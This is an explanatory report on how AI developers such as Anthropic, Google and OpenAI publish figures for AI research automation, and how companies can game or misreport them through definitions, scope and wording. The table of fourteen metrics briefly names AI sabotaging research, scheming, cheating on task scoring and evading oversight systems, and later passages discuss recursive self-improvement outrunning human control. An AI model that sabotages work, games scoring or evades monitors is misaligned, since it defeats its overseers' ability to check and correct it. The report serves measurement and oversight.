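# Gaming and Misreporting of AI Research Automation Figures

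## What developers report about automated AI research, and what counts as gaming

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do parts of AI development, from writing code and running experiments to choosing research directions. Companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, already use their own models for this. Some of them publish automation figures, which are numbers for how much of the work AI does or how much faster it makes the work.

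Nearly all of this information is public because a company chose to release it. Investors, job candidates, regulators and the people who run the companies' own safety policies all read the figures. A developer may want some of these readers to see a high number and others to see a low one, so the figures need careful reading even when nobody has done anything wrong.

### The work, and what automating it means

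There is no agreed way to classify the tasks in AI research and development (R&D). *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) uses one simple way, separating the tasks of research scientists from those of research engineers. It reports on a workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing time. Engineers write the code for experiments, monitor them to prevent crashes, fix bugs, and build the datasets and simulated environments in which models train. So far AI seems to help most with engineering, especially coding.

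*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI R&D into stages: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. In its usage, automation can apply to any stage and to any degree. A model that suggests hypotheses to a person counts, and so do teams of artificial researchers that carry out every stage. The term therefore covers both a programmer who accepts a suggested line of code and an agent that works unsupervised.

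AI can also add work that nobody would otherwise have done. An employee of a leading AI company told the workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand training environments, far more than he could have made alone. If we counted environments, we would attribute almost all of them to AI, though AI replaced very little human labour.

### Four kinds of figure

An automation share is the fraction of work attributed to AI, measured in units such as lines of code, tasks or hours. Google's was 50% of new code, according to Chan and colleagues, who cite an earnings call by its parent company, Alphabet. In its Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic used words instead of a percentage, stating that its model Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into its production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

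An automation level rates how independently AI does a task, from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no human involved). In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That percentage can change if the definition of "leads" changes or if the total pool of work being measured changes.

Uplift is how many times more productive a person is with AI than without it, and the easiest way to estimate it is to ask staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a recent estimate from informal Slack polls, in which Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model put their own uplift at about 12 on average.

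Acceleration is how many times as fast a whole developer's AI capabilities improve as in a stated earlier period. The main example is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's composite index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

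The figures reported for Anthropic within about three months were a "large majority", 26%, 12 and 1.9, and they are compatible. Suppose AI makes half the work on a project twelve times faster and leaves the other half unchanged. The project then takes 1/2 + 1/24 of its old time, or about 54%, and goes roughly 1.85 times as fast. Toner and colleagues discuss this pattern as Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. As some parts of a system get faster, further speedups to those parts help the whole less, because the unchanged parts take up most of the remaining time. The numbers in the example are invented, and nobody has shown that Anthropic's work divides this way.

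Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, assumed that a line of code was still worth as much as before, applied standard economic models, and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with him. Even by his estimate, the eightfold increase in code does not mean an eightfold increase in research output.

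### The fourteen metrics of Chan and colleagues

Chan and colleagues proposed measurements that would let companies and outsiders track automation and its effects. They sorted the measurements into four groups and rated each one for sensitivity, or roughly how much a company might mind sharing it.

| Group | Metric | What it records | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | 1. AI performance on R&D evaluations | Scores on tasks such as replicating papers or picking ideas to test | Low |
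| Experimental | 2. Comparison with humans and mixed teams | How AI alone, people alone and the two together do on R&D tasks | Low to moderate |
| Experimental | 3. Oversight red-teaming | How often oversight systems catch an AI that has instructions to sabotage the work | Low to moderate |
| Experimental | 4. Misalignment evaluations | Tendencies towards sabotage, scheming or cheating on a task's scoring | Low to moderate |
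| Experimental | 5. Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing needed to reach a given score | Low to moderate |
| Survey | 6. Staff views | Self-reported AI use and productivity gains, by type of task | Low |
| Survey | 7. AI in high-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions on training runs, computing and deployment | High |
| Operational | 8. Researcher time | How researchers' time divides among activities, from tracking software | Low to moderate |
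| Operational | 9. Oversight retrospectives | Share of AI-generated outputs with defects, by level of review | Moderate to high |
| Operational | 10. Subversion incidents | Number and severity of real attempts by AI to subvert R&D | Moderate to high |
| Organisational | 11. Headcount | Number and seniority of researchers, and the spread of their performance | Moderate to high |
| Organisational | 12. Compute distribution | Split of computing among training, experiments, internal use and customers | High |
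| Organisational | 13. Capital share | Computing costs as a percentage of R&D spending | Moderate |
| Organisational | 14. Permission lists | What AI may do, and with how much human approval | Moderate to high |

The list includes neither a simple share of AI-written code nor a single rating of how much research AI leads. Chan and colleagues argue that no single metric tracks automation well, but that using several together can offset the weaknesses of each.

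Benchmark scores and staff surveys are the two least sensitive metrics, and both are easy to collect. Chan and colleagues expect companies to share strong benchmark results for marketing and recruiting, while weak results "could be omitted or selectively reported". They expect much the same of surveys and compute efficiency. A company that leads on compute efficiency may advertise its number, while one that lags may not disclose it. Comparing AI with mixed teams could embarrass a company whatever the result, because a win for mixed teams would undercut the marketing of AI agents and a win for AI alone may alarm the public. These are predictions based on incentives, and Chan and colleagues do not document a case.

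### Why outsiders want the figures

One reason is that as AI takes over more of the research, the people overseeing it may understand less of it and have less time to check it. Some of the fourteen metrics are meant to detect this. Chan and colleagues see cause for serious concern if AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in its output also rise.

Pace also matters because faster progress leaves companies, governments and the public less time to notice a dangerous capability and respond to it. A developer may also use its best models internally for months before anyone outside sees them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a post by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who says outside observers find it hard to tell how fast things are moving because most research happens inside the laboratories.

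Developers also set safety thresholds for research automation. Anthropic's policy, as Chan and colleagues describe it, sets one at the compression of "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". OpenAI's framework has a "High" level for models whose effect equals giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with a 2024 baseline. A value or finding that brings safety duties is a trigger, so when a figure feeds a trigger, a higher figure can bring new duties. These thresholds are no longer remote, and thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying, after the assessment, that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

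Good figures are better suited to showing what is happening now in AI research automation than to settling arguments about where it leads. Participants in the 2025 workshop were split between those who expected rapid progress and those who expected a plateau, and Toner and colleagues found that each side could explain away evidence that favoured the other.

### Error, definition, scope, behaviour and falsehood

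Gaming means changing definitions, scope or behaviour to move a figure without a matching change in what the figure is meant to measure. Misreporting means stating a figure that the reporter knows, or should know, gives a false picture. The two can overlap, and many odd-looking figures involve neither. To illustrate the differences, a hypothetical developer counts all the code its teams merged last quarter and finds that AI wrote 60% of it.

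- Honest error: a logging tool counts some lines twice, and the developer publishes 66%. It issues a correction when an engineer finds the fault.
- A favourable but disclosed definition: the developer publishes 85% and explains alongside the number that it counts every line an AI tool touched, including lines that people later rewrote.
- Selective scoping: a share of 50% would bring an outside audit. The developer works out the share for each team, sees which teams are highest, leaves them out and publishes 48% for "core research".
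- A real change of behaviour to move the figure: managers tell staff to run finished code through an AI tool for reformatting. The share climbs to 80% and the logs are accurate, but the research goes no faster.
- False statement: the internal dashboard shows 60%, and the developer tells the regulator 45%.

A disclosed definition and a selective scope can produce the same number. They differ in whether the developer made the choice because of the result and whether the reader can see it. Large differences between figures also arise in good faith. Anthropic's technical document for its model Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because METR added newer models that Anthropic had not released. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate drops to 1.4 when the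 data include other companies' models.

Changed behaviour is an awkward category because a developer can game the figure this way without putting anything untrue in a document. But a developer that actually hands less research to AI to stay under a trigger is not gaming the figure. The amount of research done by AI has fallen along with the figure, which may be what the rule was meant to achieve.

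### The evidence that anyone has done it

There appears to be no publicly proven case of a developer deliberately gaming an automation figure. The closest thing to one involves Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentator's account of METR's findings, compares that wording with the private version, which METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less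 than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, and finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

On Brinsa's account, Anthropic's public sentence was more confident than its private reasoning. The facts do not establish that Anthropic intended to mislead: 1.97 is less than two, the company believed its estimate leaned high, and it gave METR the version that contained the doubt itself. The case looks most like Anthropic chose favourable wording and left out the uncertainty.

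Staff estimates have also drawn suspicion. In a LessWrong thread started by wunan, participants discuss a developer's report of self-assessed uplift among heavy users, with a median of 2 and a mean above 3. Some suspicion is expressed that the numbers are inflated, along with a reminder that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, which would be an honest error. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it also criticized the staff survey's method, citing its sample size, the detail of its questions and its framing.

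The evidence on understated figures is mainly a warning from Chan and colleagues that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention. They note that outsiders would find this hard to check because the companies collect the data. Even METR, which had unusual access, could not publish most of what it found most informative because Anthropic redacted it. The lack of a proven case is therefore weak evidence about how often gaming happens.

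### Questions to put to any figure

1. Who published it, and does that developer gain from a high number or from a low one?
2. If it is a share of code, what counts as AI-written, and what is the total?
3. If it rates how independently AI works, who assigned the ratings, and what work did they leave out?
4. If it rests on staff estimates, whom did the developer ask, and in what words?
5. Does it sit just short of a trigger?
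6. Has the figure become a target inside the company, so that staff have a reason to push it?
7. Does it fit the developer's computing, its staffing and the progress of its models?
8. What would the developer lose by telling a regulator the truth, and what would it lose if a false figure came to light?
9. Which rule fixes the definition, and can the developer change it between one report and the next?
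10. Who outside the company has checked the figure, what could they see, and could an employee who knew it was wrong safely say so?
11. After those answers, how much weight can the figure bear?

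## Who gains from a high figure and who gains from a low one

The first thing to ask about a figure is whether its publisher gains from a high number or a low one, and often it gains from both. In November 2026, Anthropic was selling shares to the public for the first time while still working out whether its models had crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. Fast, AI-driven research was part of what it offered investors, and it was also what the threshold was meant to detect.

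### The audiences of one figure

The table shows which way each audience probably pushes the figure. These predictions are based on incentives, and nobody appears to have measured how much these incentives change published figures.

| Audience | Usually rewards | Why | When the pull is strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | A high figure | Faster research suggests better models and lower labour costs | Before a share sale, and before insiders may sell |
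| Recruits | A high figure | Researchers want powerful tools and a place on the leading team | When rivals are bidding for the same people |
| Customers | A high figure | The developer is the first user of its own product | At a model launch |
| Rivals and partners | A high figure | It suggests a lead that others will struggle to close | When developers compete for funding or computing |
| Regulators | A low figure | A high one supports new duties | While a bill or rule is pending |
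| The developer's safety policy | A low figure | Crossing a trigger brings costly safeguards | When estimates get close to the trigger |
| A worried public | A low figure | A high one suggests that people are losing control | After an accident |
| Staff who fear for their jobs | A low figure | A high one suggests that the company needs fewer people | Before a reorganisation or a hiring freeze |

Real audiences have more mixed interests than this. Anthropic's employees may worry about their jobs, but many also own shares, and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading. Other staff want the industry to slow down, and a high figure gives them useful evidence. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and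 colleagues, 2026) cites *Pacing the Frontier*, an open statement of July 2026 signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies.

A high headline number may impress rivals, but the detail behind it could help them catch up. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, used this argument to defend the company's redactions to METR's November assessment. Scripps News quotes him as saying that explaining the speedup "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". A developer with that worry has a reason to publish the number and withhold the method, whether it wants the number to be high or low.

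The incentive to report a high figure should be strongest in the months before a share sale. For Anthropic, those months had begun by 1 June 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The incentive continued after trading began on 19 November. Most existing holders must keep at least part of their shares for up to 180 days, and the co-founders and largest holders for up to 365, so many insiders will still care about the price well into 2027.

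Developers have more reason to report a low figure while lawmakers are considering new rules. On 23 July 2026, members of the US House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, both of which would give federal officials emergency powers, according to Pistillo and colleagues. On 16 November, California's Government Operations Agency recommended making developers report automation levels. Anthropic's shares began trading three days later, so in the same week the company had reason to report a high figure and reason to report a low one.

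The kind of document may matter more than the date. Anthropic's public Risk Report in August put the speedup from AI below a factor of two, although the company had a share sale in prospect all month and a simple theory would predict its highest figures then. METR later judged that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Scripps News. In September, Anthropic published a much more striking figure in a post on the pace of AI development, reporting that Claude's share of "led" work had risen from under 1% to 26% in six months. A high number in a risk report bears directly on the company's safety duties, while one in a research post mostly attracts attention. However, the two documents measured different things, and two are too few to establish a pattern.

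### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, which includes the prospectus that buyers read. Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November. The original was 335 pages long, with 93 pages on risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) highlights a warning that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

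Several of the risks concern recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Anthropic warned that flaws could pass from one model to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

The amendment added third-quarter results and new text on AI safety (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). In the new text, Anthropic told investors that it may soon meet its own policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (quoted in Pistillo et al.). According to *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, UA.News' summary of a TechCrunch report, the statement concerns future models. Anthropic was still evaluating the data and had not identified any current model as over the threshold.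 It also admitted that it had not always noticed significant accelerations straight away and might miss them again.

That admission affects how we read the sentence before it. "We have not identified a current model as over the threshold" can be true even when "no current model is over the threshold" is false. A company that has been late to notice accelerations before could be late this time. METR's review of the August report and Ajeya Cotra's remark about the threshold were both less reassuring.

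The definition concerns the speed of progress and AI's part in it, so a developer could meet it while people still direct the work. The UA.News headline calls this a "self-improvement threshold", which could instead suggest that AI is about to start building itself. Anthropic told investors that it did not currently expect to be able to use Claude safely to design new frontier models fully autonomously, without meaningful human oversight. It was considering changing its policy to preserve human control. According to Pistillo and colleagues, one option was to require "human review and approval of certain decisions", though Anthropic had not yet said which decisions.

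The same filing also makes a commercial case for automation. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the original version of the filing, thezvi reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and reads Anthropic as claiming that it will lose to its rivals if it does not get there. An investor who accepts both this case and the filing's warning about control is buying into a process that the company says it needs but may be unable to control.

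Investors bought Anthropic's shares anyway. The company set a price range of $70 to $78 a share on 10 November, then sold about 980 million shares at $83 on 18 November. It raised $81.3 billion, a record for an initial public offering. The shares opened at $111.50 the next day. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that the underwriters also held an option on up to 147 million more shares at the debut.

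### How developers pitch automation to investors, customers and recruits

Google reported its share of AI-written code on an earnings call, so investors were the figure's first audience. OpenAI instead reported, in November 2026, that its research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. Neither figure measures the speed of research. Unlike a share of code, which cannot exceed 100%, the workday ratio has no upper limit, and it can rise simply because staff run more agents in parallel.

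An investor also cannot compare the companies with each other, because Anthropic has published automation levels as overall shares, while OpenAI has published how often its agents succeed at different categories of task. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, complain that companies disclose such information "voluntarily, sporadically, and each according to its own metrics". A company that picks its own measure can pick one on which it looks good. This may explain the mismatch, though the companies may also just have different data.

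Anthropic gave its code figure more precisely to customers than to readers of a safety document. The August Risk Report described the share as a "large majority", while the November announcement of the models Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, a page for customers, put it at more than 90%. The two statements are compatible, and the share may have risen in between.

Revenue per employee can sound like an automation figure, but it also depends on prices, demand and how much equipment supports each worker. It can be high at an oil company, for example. thezvi notes from the S-1 material that each Anthropic employee supports over $6.6 million of yearly revenue, based on a headcount of about 5,300. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, so the revenue can't simply be credited to AI automating its employees' work.

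There is less public evidence about how companies use these figures in recruiting, and the same figure could attract one candidate and put off another. Anthropic has reported that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. A senior researcher might see that as a chance to direct dozens of agents, while a junior engineer might conclude that the company regards people as the bottleneck.

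### Why a costless claim carries little information

Suppose half of all developers have automated most of their research. Any developer can announce that its research is "mostly automated", nobody can check the announcement, and there is no penalty for a false one. If 90% of the developers that have automated most of their research make the announcement, and 80% of the others do too, then hearing it from a developer should raise our estimate of the probability that it is true from 50% to about 53%, which is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40).

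If penalties cut the share of unautomated developers who make the claim from 80% to 20%, the claim should raise our estimate to about 82%, or 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10). These numbers are invented, but they show that a claim's value as evidence depends on how often developers would make it if it were false.

Economists call messages that are free to send and impossible to check "cheap talk." In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that such messages can still be informative when the speaker and listener want similar things, but become less informative as their interests diverge. A developer about to sell shares wants a higher price than its buyers do, so its claims about automation deserve less trust.

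An automation figure may be more believable when investors and regulators both see it. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989), Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed that a speaker may be believable in public even when neither audience would believe the same speaker in private. A developer that exaggerates to investors risks alarming its regulator, and one that plays the figure down for the regulator risks disappointing investors. But this only works if both audiences get the same figure. Both risks are much smaller if the developer can tell investors what share of its code AI writes and give regulators an estimate of how much AI speeds up its research.

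### What securities liability adds

US securities law makes some false claims expensive. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement contained a materially false statement or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company cannot use this defence.

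Section 11 does not cover an ordinary blog post or product page. Investors who sue over those normally rely on Rule 10b-5, the general anti-fraud rule, and must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. An automation figure in a prospectus therefore deserves more trust than the same figure in a launch announcement, but the SEC has not approved it. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus.

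The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements. It protects a company from private lawsuits over a forecast if the company attached meaningful warnings, or if the plaintiff cannot prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. Congress excluded statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so Anthropic did not have this protection when it told buyers that it "may soon" meet its threshold. It would probably have the protection for a similar sentence in a later annual report, which would make that sentence weaker evidence.

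The exclusion does not make a company liable for every forecast that turns out wrong. Courts can still find that clear warnings made a forecast harmless. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong, but it can mislead if the speaker omits important facts about its basis. In a dispute over "may soon", a court would want to know what the company's internal estimates showed on the day it filed.

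The law also gives companies a reason to list too many risks rather than too few, because they may be sued if a risk they left out comes true but seldom face consequences for listing one that doesn't. Jay Ritter, a specialist in public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that sprawling risk lists are common in these filings. A general warning that AI might speed up research too much is therefore weak evidence that the company expects it to happen. Anthropic's admission that it had been slow to spot earlier accelerations is better evidence, because a lawyer drafting standard warnings would have had little reason to invent it.

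Securities law also does little to prevent figures that are too low, because damages under Section 11 depend on a fall in the share price. A buyer who discovers that automation had gone further than the prospectus suggested may well have made money. Investors would have a case mainly if the low figure had hidden a risk that later harmed the company, such as a government order to stop training.

### The AI-washing cases

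AI-washing means exaggerating how much AI a product or company uses. Two cases from 2025 turn on automation rates.

In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the SEC also sued him. Nate was a shopping app that was supposed to complete online purchases for its users. Prosecutors allege that Saniger told investors the app did this with AI and without human intervention, apart from unusual cases. They say the real automation rate was effectively zero and that contractors in the Philippines made the purchases by hand. They also say investors put in more than $40 million. The rates in the indictment are only allegations unless a court has found them proved.

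Presto Automation sold an AI system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. In January 2025 the SEC issued a settled order finding that Presto had misleadingly claimed its product eliminated the need for human order-taking, when the vast majority of orders needed human help. Bloomberg had reported in December 2023, from Presto's filings, that off-site workers helped with more than 70% of orders. Presto agreed to stop violating the law, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC imposed no fine, citing the company's cooperation and poor finances.

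Both cases concern products. There appears to be no enforcement case yet over a developer's figures for its own research, and one would be harder to bring. An order at a drive-through either needed a worker or did not, and somebody paid the worker. When an engineer and an AI agent spend a week on an experiment together, there may be no agreed answer to how much of it the agent did, so a developer could defend a wide range of numbers without telling a provable lie. Both cases also involve overstatement, so they offer no precedent for pursuing a developer that kept its automation figure low.

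### Are the warnings sincere, or are they advertising?

Some readers take developers' warnings about fast automation as admissions against interest, and there is a good deal to support this reading. A company that tells the public it may soon cross its own safety threshold invites lawmakers to act, and makes it harder to claim later that nobody could have known. Such warnings also carry legal risk. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Lawyers for such a coalition would presumably cite the S-1 as evidence of knowledge.

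Others see such warnings as marketing, because saying that your product may soon speed up its own development also implies that it is extremely good. An executive can be sincerely frightened by a capability and still know that investors will pay for it. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that the company wants investors' money for "a race to more autonomous AI" even though it admits that safety work may fall behind.

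The share price doesn't show clearly which of these views is right. Anthropic priced the offering above its range and enlarged it from 825 million shares after it had made the new disclosure and METR had published, which suggests the warning was not very expensive. But The Tech Portal puts the company's value at the offer price at about $1.5 trillion, counting all employee options and awards, compared with the $2 trillion under discussion in early October. Revenue growth had slowed in the meantime and the company had slipped to an operating loss, so nobody can isolate the warning's effect.

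The advertising theory also fits poorly with the filing's text. If Anthropic were using danger to sell shares, we would expect the filing to dwell on it. thezvi complains instead that the company plays the danger down "quite a lot", mentions existential risk only briefly, and tries to sound like a normal business. Redacting METR's most informative evidence of acceleration also makes little sense as advertising, although McCandlish called that evidence commercially sensitive, which a company might say whatever its motives.

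Actions that cost money would be better evidence than any wording. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reprints his message. The S-1 is more guarded on thezvi's reading: Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators on its own, but will do the rest of the pacing only if the whole industry joins in. Keeping the promise will be informative the first time that waiting would let a rival get ahead.

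## Checking what a share of AI-written code counts

A developer can often report a high or low share of AI-written code, whichever it wants, without saying anything false. The share is the code credited to AI divided by all the code counted, and the developer chooses what to include in both.

Programmers keep code in repositories, shared stores that record every change. They save their work in small steps called commits, then bundle the commits into a pull request to ask colleagues to review the change. If the reviewers approve, someone merges the change into the main codebase. AI can help through autocomplete, which finishes a line while a person types, or as an agent that writes a whole change from an instruction.

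### One invented month

Suppose a developer's teams merge 100,000 lines of code in a month. Agents wrote 60,000 lines that nobody edited. Agents also drafted 15,000 lines that people then edited, autocomplete supplied 10,000, and people typed the other 15,000. The work went through 400 pull requests, and agents alone made 120 of them.

| What the developer counts | Calculation | AI share |
|---|---|---|
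| Pull requests that agents made alone | 120 / 400 | 30% |
| Unedited agent lines, with 50,000 lines of generated files in the total only | 60,000 / 150,000 | 40% |
| Unedited agent lines still present after 30 days | 40,000 / 75,000 | 53% |
| Unedited agent lines (the strict share) | 60,000 / 100,000 | 60% |
| Every line that AI wrote, drafted or completed (the broad share) | 85,000 / 100,000 | 85% |
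| The broad share, with 50,000 lines of generated files on both sides | 135,000 / 150,000 | 90% |
| The broad share, with 100,000 lines of agents' one-off scripts on both sides | 185,000 / 200,000 | 92.5% |
| Pull requests with at least one AI-written line | 380 / 400 | 95% |

The 30-day row assumes that teams soon deleted 20,000 of the unedited agent lines and 5,000 of the others. The last row assumes that only 20 pull requests contained no AI-written code.

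All eight shares describe the same month's work, and each is true if the developer explains what it counts. If developers publish only "AI writes X% of our code", readers can't tell whether one reporting 40% uses AI any differently from one reporting 92.5%.

### How each choice moves the share

Counting lines favours whoever makes the longest changes. If all 60,000 unedited agent lines were in the 120 pull requests that agents made alone, those averaged 500 lines each, while the other 280 averaged about 143. That difference would explain why agents are credited with 60% of the lines but only 30% of the pull requests. Neither unit is right in general, because a routine change may be longer than one that took a week of thought.

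A developer that counts lines must also decide how to count deletions. Willison (2025) quotes Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, as saying that over 30 days he made 259 pull requests and 497 commits, which added 40,000 lines and removed 38,000, and that Claude wrote every line. The code grew by about 2,000 lines. If a colleague had written 2,000 new lines by hand and deleted nothing, AI would have written about 95% of the lines the two added but accounted for 50% of the net growth.

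The stage at which the developer counts matters just as much. Programmers reject many suggestions, so a count of suggested code includes text that nobody used. Merged code has at least passed whatever review the company requires. Survival for 30 days is some further evidence that code is good, although a planned rewrite can remove good code and bad code can survive unnoticed. Counting at 30 days lowers the AI share only if teams delete AI-written lines faster than other lines. That is an assumption in the invented month, and a real developer would have to check it.

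Edited drafts are harder to classify. A person who changes one name in a 200-line AI draft shouldn't be credited with the whole file, nor should the AI if the person rewrote 190 of the lines. A developer could compare the draft with the merged version and credit each line to whoever last changed it. This is more accurate, but it gives almost no credit to a person who finds the one wrong line in a draft. Autocomplete raises a similar problem, since a programmer who types half a line has often already decided what the rest should be.

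Generated files can raise or lower the share. Programmers have long used ordinary, non-AI software to generate code, for example by turning a short description of a data format into thousands of lines. If a developer credits these lines to AI, the broad share in the invented month rises from 85% to 90%. If it includes them in the total without crediting AI, the strict share falls from 60% to 40%. The cleanest treatment is to leave them out of both the AI-written count and the total.

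Tests are real work, but they can be long and repetitive, which makes them easy to hand to an agent. If a person writes a difficult 20-line function and an agent writes 80 lines of tests for it, AI wrote 80% of the code, even though the person arguably did all the hard work. Throwaway scripts, such as one a researcher requests to plot a single graph and runs once, raise the share even more because agents produce so many of them.

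The choice of repositories can matter more than any of this. Suppose half the lines in the invented month belong to a customer app, where agents wrote 80%, and half to the code that trains new models, where they wrote 40%. The company-wide strict share is still 60%, but the developer could truthfully publish 80% for "our product code" or 40% for "core research code". The 40% is the most relevant number for judging AI research automation, and publishing only the company-wide average would hide it.

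### The figures developers have published

| Developer | Date | Share | Definition as far as stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2024 | Over 25% | New code that AI generated and engineers reviewed and accepted |
| Google | Fall 2025 | 50% | New code that AI generated |
| Google | April 2026 | 75% | New code that AI generated |
| Anthropic | Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Code merged into Anthropic's codebase that Claude wrote |
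| Anthropic | May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | Over 90% | Code merged into Anthropic's codebase that Claude wrote |
| Microsoft | April 2025 | 20–30% | Code in some repositories and projects "written by software" |

The statements people usually quote for Google's three percentages don't give a unit, a rule for edited drafts or a list of repositories, so the percentages may not form one series. Google published a precise definition for an earlier figure. *AI in Software Engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) divided the characters that engineers accepted from autocomplete by the sum of those characters and the ones engineers typed, leaving out pasted text. The result was 50% in June 2024, four months before Google's chief executive told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of new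 code. Automation had almost certainly not halved in that time, so the two figures must have measured different things.

The rise from 25% to 75% is therefore hard to interpret. Google's engineers moved from autocomplete to agents during those 18 months, and a method designed to count accepted characters may not suit an agent that writes whole files. Readers can't tell from the headline numbers whether Google kept the same definition throughout. The trend is probably real, since most changes of definition would be unlikely to triple the share, but the exact rate of increase is unreliable.

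Anthropic has given the fullest definition of any in the group. It explains in a footnote to *When AI builds itself* that its figure of over 80% covers lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. It calls the figure conservative because its attribution system has gaps and because the lines it can't attribute include generated files that no person wrote by hand. It adds that its leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

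A rough check supports the claim that the figure is conservative. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, so even if only a fifth of it lacked an attribution to Claude, that fifth would be 1.6 times what they merged per day in 2024. Engineers probably weren't writing more code by hand than before they had agents. More likely, much of the unattributed code came from Claude or from ordinary code generators.

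The Decoder, a technology news site, still used the broader figure in its headline, reporting that Claude writes over 90% of Anthropic's code. It gave the measured figure of more than 80% in the article.

Anthropic's wording in November almost matches its wording in May. Pistillo and colleagues quote the November statement from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026): "more than 90%" of the code merged into the codebase "was authored by Claude". The similarity suggests that the November figure uses the narrower definition, in which case the rise since May would be real, but the quoted sentence doesn't repeat the footnote. Anthropic could also have raised the share by fixing gaps in its attribution system. If a developer's logs miss 5,000 of the 60,000 agent lines in the invented month, it reports 55%. Repairing the logs raises the reported share to 60%, although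 nobody is working differently.

Press accounts can also change the unit. Laurence, in *Anthropic dévoile Claude Fable 5.2*, reports in French that Claude writes more than 90% of the *modifications* merged into Anthropic's code, with human supervision. A reader could take *modifications* to mean changes or pull requests instead of lines, and the invented month shows how much the shares can differ between these units.

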